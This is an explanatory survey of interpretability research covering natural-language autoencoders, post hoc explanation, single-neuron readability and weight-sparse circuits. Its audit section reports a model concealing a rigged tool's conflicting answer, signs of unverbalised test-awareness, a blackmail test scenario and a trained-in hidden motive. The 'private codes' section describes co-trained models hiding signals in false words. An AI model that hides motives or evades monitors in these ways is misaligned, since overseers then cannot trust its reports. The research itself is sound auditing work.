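Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the line break, before the second line existed, the description of the activation already mentioned a rabbit. To check whether this had anything to do with the rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. They then pushed the model's real activation in the direction of the difference, Δ:

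h → h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the second line stopped ending in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt showed a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and pushed the activation to match. Odd answers became more common than with a random push, even though the edit did not add the word "odd".

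Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) prefer a weaker reading. They suggest that because the push comes from the edited words, it may act on the model much like an extra prompt line announcing a penalty for even numbers. The activation clearly affects the choice of number, but that doesn't settle whether it contains a "belief". The original behaviour was also fragile and did not appear when the researchers tried the prompt through Anthropic's public service.

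### What the descriptions found in an audit

Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one transcript, the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The auditors therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

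In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features influence the output, supported this.

The auditors also checked whether descriptions of the model's activations referred to a test when its written output did not. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in coding, although the model never mentioned a test in writing. It flagged 26% of transcripts from a standard set of programming problems and less than 1%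 of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. However, Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the activations recorded only how artificial a prompt looked.

The descriptions can also leave out information. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, its written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. The descriptions left out this suspicion even for tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

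Anthropic also ran a harder exercise, in which an AI agent had to identify a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

A description can be informative even if most of its claims are wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured informativeness and accuracy separately for four autoencoders that Anthropic released. To test informativeness, one language model saw only the description and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. To test accuracy, another language model compared each claim in the description with the text leading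 up to the activation.

| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

One source text, for example, gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the sentence was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. These names are confabulations, meaning specific claims that the source does not support.

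The percentages may overstate the problem somewhat, because an activation can contain an expectation about text that doesn't exist yet, as the rabbit rhyme showed, and a correct report of that expectation could count as unsupported. The invented names are still errors, since they contradict text the model had just read.

Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three models and found that unsupported claims and writing errors both increased as training continued and reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims in their own autoencoders, which described different models and were scored by a different judge. They also found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore recommend reading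 descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

### What the reward leaves out

The verbalizer's reward depends only on how well the reconstructor does with the text, so the verbalizer can earn a reward for a false claim. For a passage about Korean history, for example, the name of the wrong Korean king may still help the reconstructor find the right region of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but that deleting false claims related to the topic did more damage than deleting unrelated ones.

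Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested an extreme case of this by warm-starting an autoencoder on implausible statements. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The sensible content of ordinary descriptions therefore depends heavily on the summaries used in the warm start. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation. A shelf mark likewise identifies a library book without summarizing its plot.

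Lek and colleagues found another weakness in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that narrows it to "horizontal" gives real information. But the reconstructor has to return a single direction, and left and right average to zero, so its expected loss is the same as with no description at all. In general, the lowest expected loss it can reach is

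2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could lead to description z. Information that leaves this average unchanged earns nothing.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" now settles the matter. The verbalizer's reward is

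R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ runs from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation. A description earns credit at every noise level where it helps.

| Model described | Questions answered correctly, standard → Flow-NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted, standard → Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% → 80.3% | 83.7% → 71.9% |
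| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% → 83.8% | 77.8% → 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% → 78.4% | 81.3% → 72.8% |

Flow-NLA made the descriptions more accurate and kept them about as informative, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Like the earlier reward, the new one does not require claims to be true, so it is unclear why it helps as much as it does. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may account for part of the improvement.

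One can also reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model score descriptions against the source text and likely continuations of it, and added this score to the reward. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary autoencoder had wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the score referred to an academic event at a "likely university setting". Adding the score only for 50 extra rounds at the end substantially improved accuracy without making the descriptions much vaguer.

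This judge ignores claims about the model's inner state, which matter most in an audit, because it cannot check them. More training does not make up for this missing check. Bazzani and Mossing found that some abilities, such as revealing how the model solved a maths problem, peaked early and then declined while reconstruction kept improving.

### Claims that reconstruction does not need

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much each claim contributed to reconstruction. The test changes one claim in a description to a false alternative, leaves everything else alone, and measures the drop in reconstruction quality:

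Δr = r(original description) − r(description with one claim changed)

Here r is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. A grounded claim can still be false, since grounding only means that the reconstructor relies on the wording.

The released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on ordinary web text, but only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions were grounded. That 2% is a lower bound because, in a check, the test detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to contain. The score did depend on the general meaning of the text, since it kept 89% of its value after a paraphrase but only 4% after Dingeto masked the content words.

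Most of the missing details were probably not available in the activation. Probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. The verbalizer still stated details confidently, and the reconstruction score did not penalise them.

### Private codes

Dingeto then built a setting in which every fact was known. Small language models learned from 120,000 stories, each made by filling five slots in a template. The autoencoder read an activation partway through the story, after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. In one story, a character called Mia goes to a forest with a compass. The description scored 0.94, with these results for each slot:

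| Slot | In the story | In the description | Drop when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (not yet reached) | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending (not yet reached) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on "market", "mirror" and "paint", all of which were false, and made little use of the true name. Dingeto calls this kind of wording a private code. Two models trained together can come to use "market" as a signal for some pattern in the activation, regardless of the word's ordinary meaning. Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

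To confirm that the signals were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with this verbalizer. For the slots that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not due to the new reconstructor being worse overall.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden signals in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction suffered little, which is evidence against codes hidden in odd phrasing or word order. But a false mention of a "market" would keep its meaning through all of these changes, so the tests could easily miss a code of the kind Dingeto found. Whether large autoencoders contain such codes is therefore an open question.

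### RECAP: training the described model to stay readable

Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The score improved because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences, while a separate check of individual claims showed no gain. The remedy that worked was to change the model under study. RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) adds small linear predictors to that model during training and minimises

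L_LM(θ) + w L_φ(h(θ), y)

where θ stands for the model's weights, L_LM is its ordinary language-modelling loss, and L_φ measures how badly the predictors recover chosen facts y from the activation h. The number w sets the importance of the second term. In the story setting, y was the content of the slots. For ordinary text, it was mainly which words from a chosen list had recently appeared.

This is training-time enforcement, and it belongs in the lower left cell of the grid because the model doesn't have to use the readable content to produce its output.

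In the story setting, new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, new verbalizers stated them correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. Language-model loss increased by 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when the formula uses natural logarithms), which means that the model assigned about 0.1% less probability to the correct next token, on average.

Dingeto then applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, with a list of 64 words. RECAP increased the model's loss by about 0.01 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.034, so the true increase may be zero. New probes ranked a word that was present above one that was absent 97–99% of the time, compared with 77–80% without RECAP. With 512 words and a heavier weight on the second term, the loss increased by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

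The verbalizer improved much less than the probes. It was right about the chosen words 44–46% of the time on Pythia, up from 6% in the ordinary model, and still relied on some false wording. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap. Reading a RECAP model is therefore more reliable when the verbalizer makes suggestions and a probe checks them. Even when Dingeto inserted false words chosen to lower the reconstruction score as little as possible, the probe ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

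The method protects only content chosen in advance. For words outside the list, probes on the RECAP model did no better than probes on the ordinary one, and an auditor looking for an unexpected motive would not know which words to list. No one has yet tried the method on a large model. Adding it to an existing model requires further training, and it has to be applied for as long as training continues. When Dingeto trained the Pythia model further without the extra predictors, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, although applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

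## Can an explanation made after training be trusted?

The confabulations of natural-language autoencoders come largely from the way researchers reward them, so better training may reduce the problem. Critics of post hoc explanation also raise objections that would apply to a much better method. An explanation simpler than the network may have to be wrong somewhere, it may describe information that the network never uses, and a rival explanation may fit just as well. Each objection has a partial answer, but these answers help only if ordinary training leaves something readable inside a network, and researchers disagree about how much it leaves.

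### An explanation that always agreed would replace the network

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against post hoc explanation in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation that matched the network's computation on every input would be equivalent to the network, so people could use the explanation and discard the network.
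2. People explain a network after training because they have no readable replacement of this kind.
3. The explanation must therefore differ from the network on some inputs, and it misdescribes the network there.

Rudin's example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending and whose formula is secret. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to depend nonlinearly on age. A linear model cannot fit that relationship, and it may compensate with any variable that correlates with age, including race.

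The argument is strong against surrogates, which give an answer for every input, but weaker against descriptions that leave out detail, because these can still be true. For example, "more missed payments never lower the predicted risk" can be true of a loan network for every possible application, even though it doesn't predict any applicant's risk and so could not replace the network.

An explanation can be true and still mislead. For example, an applicant may be told, correctly, that the network took their debt into account when it refused them a loan, even though the refusal also depended on their religion. One remedy is to specify what the explanation covers, such as every factor that changes the predicted risk by more than one percentage point. If religion had that large an effect, leaving it out would make the explanation false, and an experimenter could catch the error.

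Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. A team that included Rudin built the loan network with ten named groups of inputs, and its named layer did not measurably reduce accuracy. Where such a model exists, there is little reason to prefer a black box with an explanation attached. But nobody yet has a readable model that can write software or hold a conversation as well as a large language model.

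### Information that the network never uses

Suppose that an activation in a loan network holds two numbers, h₁ for debt and h₂ for postcode, and that the remaining layers compute

risk = σ(2h₁ + 0 × h₂)

A probe can read the postcode from this activation perfectly. But an explanation that attributes a refusal to the postcode is false, because changing h₂ cannot change the risk. The probe shows only that the information is present, and the output may depend entirely on something else. Real networks can also carry unused information, since the ordinary loss does not penalise it.

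In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct a sentence from the activation that a language model produces at the sentence's full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect at every layer they tested in seven language models. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the language models use the information, because the output they had reproduced was that of the decoder they had trained.

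Interventions can answer the objection. In the example above, changing h₁ changes the risk, while changing h₂ does not.

Interventions can also mislead. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations, steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. An experimenter who had tried only one strength would have named the vector's direction after one of the four tasks, and the intervention would have seemed to confirm the name. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. A successful intervention is better evidence when the experimenter found the direction without searching for that effect, and when the direction also predicts the results of new interventions.

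A failed intervention can mislead too. If two parts of a network hold the same information, removing either one may change nothing.

### Several explanations that fit

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on neural networks has the same weakness. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some methods based on interventions have produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

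If a method can find a good-looking explanation where there is nothing to explain, it can probably find several for behaviour that does need explaining. Méloux and another group of colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) by training small networks on logical functions and listing every candidate explanation. Several sub-networks reproduced the same behaviour, and a single sub-network could often be interpreted as more than one set of logical steps. The competing explanations were equally good by the field's usual standards, so a researcher who had stopped at the first would have had no grounds for preferring it.

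Explanations of equally accurate networks can also conflict. Two networks that predict loan defaults could both be right 74% of the time, with one relying mostly on missed payments and the other mostly on the age of the applicant's accounts. A lender who explains the first has learned little about why people default, since the second predicts default equally well from different information.

A refused loan applicant wants to know about the network that made the decision, so what another network would have done is irrelevant. It becomes relevant when the lender retrains the network every month, because last month's explanation may not apply to the new network, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

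Explanations of the same deployed network can conflict, and the fact that they all describe that network does not help to choose between them. Some conflicts are only apparent, as when one explanation refers to debt and another to the column of the form that contains it. An experimenter can resolve others by finding an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. If no such intervention exists, the choice does not matter for predicting or controlling the network, but it still matters to a scientist who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

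Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state the alternatives, test the explanation against them, and report the uncertainty in their estimate. One obvious alternative is a network with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random sparse autoencoders show how much such a comparison can affect the interpretation of a score.

### Words and positions inside an activation

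Symbolic representations need a way to record order. Suppose a network represents "cats" as (1, 2) and "dogs" as (3, 1), and represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its words. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation, because the nouns sum to (4, 3) in either order and the verb adds the same numbers to both.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks solve this problem with role-and-filler vectors, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 1987 under the name of tensor product representations. The filler is the word and the role is its position, and each has its own list of numbers. To combine them, one multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. With (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, the nouns give:

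| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| Object | (0, 0, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 2) |
| Sum | (1, 2, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1, 2) |

The sums now differ. The general formula is

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where the f's are fillers, the r's are roles, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Because W mixes the numbers together, no single number in the activation has to correspond to a word, and the structure can be there without being visible.

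The test does not change the network's weights. McCoy and colleagues choose a set of roles, fit the numbers in the formula to bring E as close as possible to the network's activations, then replace those activations with E and run the rest of the network. If the network still gives the right answer, the formula has captured what the later layers need.

The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Roles that count a letter's position from both ends had an average success rate of at least 97.3% in every combination of four designs and three tasks. This result is informative because the method can fail. Giving every letter the same role, so that the formula records which letters are present but not their order, worked badly on all three tasks, but it worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order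 is irrelevant. Roles based on a letter's neighbours also did worse than roles based on its position from both ends, even though there were 729 neighbour roles to fit and only 21 position roles.

The harder test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences in three ways, such as turning active into passive. McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations for the variable part of each prompt, at every layer, with the formula's output. The best set of roles was based on the structure of the task, such as "adjective describing the object", with each token's activation representing the current word and all earlier ones. With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's on all six tasks. Similar accuracy doesn't mean the model made the same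 mistakes after the replacement, and on syllogisms the original model was right only 76% of the time.

### Moving an adjective by editing activations

Replacing whole activations shows that the formula contains enough for the task. To find out whether the model responds to the individual parts, McCoy and colleagues edited one pair at a time:

new activation = old activation − (old word in its role) + (new word in its role)

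In −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Editing a role keeps the word but changes its position. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. The model then gave the output expected for "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked in 98.0% of cases and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

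This is good evidence of use, and Hewitt's warning largely does not apply, because the researchers fitted the formula to activations rather than searching for edits that produced the desired answers. The edits also show where the information is. Editing the activations at a word's own position was nearly enough to change its identity. Changing its role also required editing the activations of other words, and success fell substantially without those edits.

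The formula might have memorised each pair, with one entry for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting it, such as the letter C in third position, then tested it on them. If a network stored every pair separately, the best way to handle n withheld pairs would be to match the leftover items to the leftover positions at random, which succeeds once in n! attempts, or one time in six for three pairs. The formula beat that rate in nearly all cases, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

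The researchers supplied the roles themselves, using a parsing procedure written for each task. The experiments therefore don't show how the model identifies a word as the object. An auditor who didn't already know a task's structure also couldn't apply the method as it stands. The prompts were built from templates with a limited vocabulary.

The model also does not follow the formula exactly. For longer sentences, a decoder trained on real full-stop activations from the middle layer of GPT-OSS reconstructed 71% of sentences from those activations and 96% from the formula's imitation of them. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model contains a noisy version of the symbolic structure and the formula a clean one. This difference makes the formula a less faithful explanation of the model, even though it raises the reconstruction score.

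Networks trained in the ordinary way also often fail to handle new combinations, an ability that symbolic structure might be expected to provide. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on sentences where a word such as "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build orderly representations only for combinations in its training data. If so, a description in terms of roles and fillers could be accurate on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones, where an auditor would most want to rely on it.

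### Symbols in the problem or in the mechanism

A network can behave as if it followed symbolic rules without containing any. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks now combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from few examples to a degree comparable to people. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. These abilities have traditionally been used to argue that human minds must work with symbols, but they cannot establish a symbolic mechanism on their own, since they also appear in systems that nobody built out of symbols.

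In their view, symbols describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve, while the network's own processes better explain how the problem gets solved. Language and computer code follow symbolic rules, so any system that learns to predict them well will appear to follow those rules too. A post hoc explanation built from the rules of arithmetic could then fit a network's answers because arithmetic has those rules, whatever the network does inside. They also note that misspellings and changes of capitalisation can lead a language model to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests, which a tidy system of symbols would not do.

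The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and McCoy is an author of both. Griffiths and colleagues argue mainly from behaviour, which leaves the mechanism open, and they call for experiments that intervene on networks' internal representations, as the GPT-OSS edits do. Editing a supposed symbol inside the model usually changed its answer in the expected way, which counts against the view that symbols describe only the problem, at least for these six tasks. The failures, about one edit in ten, count against the opposite view that the model simply runs a symbolic program. McCoy and colleagues take the intermediate view that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them.

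### Reading single neurons

Role-and-filler vectors spread each word across a whole activation. Other researchers have returned to explaining networks through single neurons, an approach the field had largely abandoned. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a unit in the layers that process each token separately between attention steps. Each neuron computes one number, its strength, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the activation. A neuron fires when its strength is far from zero.

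Researchers moved away from interpreting individual neurons because many appeared to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts that sparse autoencoders are meant to untangle. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence, including some that Cammarata had helped to produce. The essay attributes the hard-to-read neurons in the classifier's last layer to flaws in the network's design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

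Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately. Preliminary audits suggested that about 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one concept that grew, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might have counted two. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the thresholds.

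A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron strengths to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A language model that saw only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It would be harder to distinguish passages that activate a neuron for Colorado from passages about Utah, which have more in common with them than random text does.

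Two of their other tests are stricter. In one, simulated strengths replaced a neuron's real ones in the range where it fires strongly, and this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, agents used the descriptions to write new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks incoherent if judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or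 less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Switching off one of them and seeing no effect would therefore have been poor evidence that the model didn't use that neuron.

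Single neurons also perform reasonably well compared with tools that need extra training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

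### Too many readable parts

A network can be too complex to read as a whole even if its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. With a ten-word label for each neuron, describing what the largest model did with one token would take nearly three million words.

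The original figure of 92.2% also excluded one sub-network that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left unchanged. inneratom-ai calculates that, with this sub-network included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the necessary share to 12%, so most neurons still matter little for any given token.

Another reply concerns the text researchers test on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that interpretability work was meant to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary text may not predict it on a prompt unlike anything in the sample, and averaging over more ordinary text will not reveal the difference.

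### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found that changing how networks are trained can make them much more readable than ordinary training does. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

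Like the short messages in Cranmer and colleagues' physics networks, this constraint changes training to make the network easier to explain afterward, but it does not assign names to any part of the network.

Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of parts that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. They froze every part outside the circuit at its average value and required the circuit to reach a fixed loss on the task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuits were sufficient, since each performed its task with the rest of the network frozen, and necessary, since removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

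One circuit, with 12 parts and nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention unit uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

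The circuit for closing nested lists measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should mistake a long enough nested list for a shallow one. The full sparse model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Nobody had noticed the error before it was predicted from the circuit, so the explanation is hard to dismiss as just a plausible story.

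Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. Even in the sparse models, circuits for more complex tasks contained parts that were also used for other tasks.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went down to single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The score for a rule is

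score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

where recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight works only where the rule applies, and inverse is the share that returns when it works only everywhere else. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Same text the rule came from | New text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
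|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. They don't contradict the claims about neurons, because a neuron combines many weights and can have a clear function even if none of its weights does. The columns, which show different tests, matter as much as the rows. In Pythia-70M, a small language model with ordinary training, 12.0% of weights seemed to have an explanation when tested on the same text used to produce it, but almost none did under the strictest test.

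Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained ordinary model, together with translators that convert each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the ordinary model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

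## How are logical rules built into training?

To build logical rules into training, researchers first write down named concepts and the rules that connect them, such as "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", and then train a network to fit them. Forcing most weights to zero also makes a network easier to read, but researchers still have to work out afterwards what each part does. A rule can be added as a penalty that raises the loss when the network's outputs break it, or as a layer that the network must use to compute its answer. With either method, the network can satisfy every rule and still learn the wrong meanings for the symbols.

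### A penalty for breaking a rule

Training changes weights in small steps, so it needs a loss that changes gradually, whereas a network's answer either obeys a logical rule or breaks it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, get around this by working with the probability of obeying the rule. Their semantic loss treats each output as the probability that one statement is true, independently of the others:

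L = −log Σₓ Πᵢ P(xᵢ)

Here x runs over every combination of true and false values that obeys the rule. P(xᵢ) is the network's output pᵢ if statement i is true in that combination, and 1 − pᵢ if it is false.

Suppose an image classifier has outputs of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for rabbit, and the rule is that exactly one is true. Three combinations obey it:

- Cat only: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336
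- Dog only: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096
- Rabbit only: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056

The probability of obeying the rule is their sum, 0.488, and the loss is −ln 0.488 = 0.717. If training moved the outputs to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability would rise to 0.747 and the loss would fall to 0.292. Outputs of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 would have the same loss, because the rule requires a single answer but doesn't specify which one, so a label is needed to identify the right answer.

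The penalty needs no labels, so training can also use unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with only 100 labels, and adding the penalty raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With labels for every image, the penalty made no real difference, since a network that fits all the labels already satisfies the rule.

They also tried harder rules on two tasks. In one, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the rule was that the marked connections must form a path between those points. In the other, it had to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi, and the rule was that the output must be a proper ranking.

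| Task | Individual outputs correct | Whole answer correct | Answer obeys the rule |
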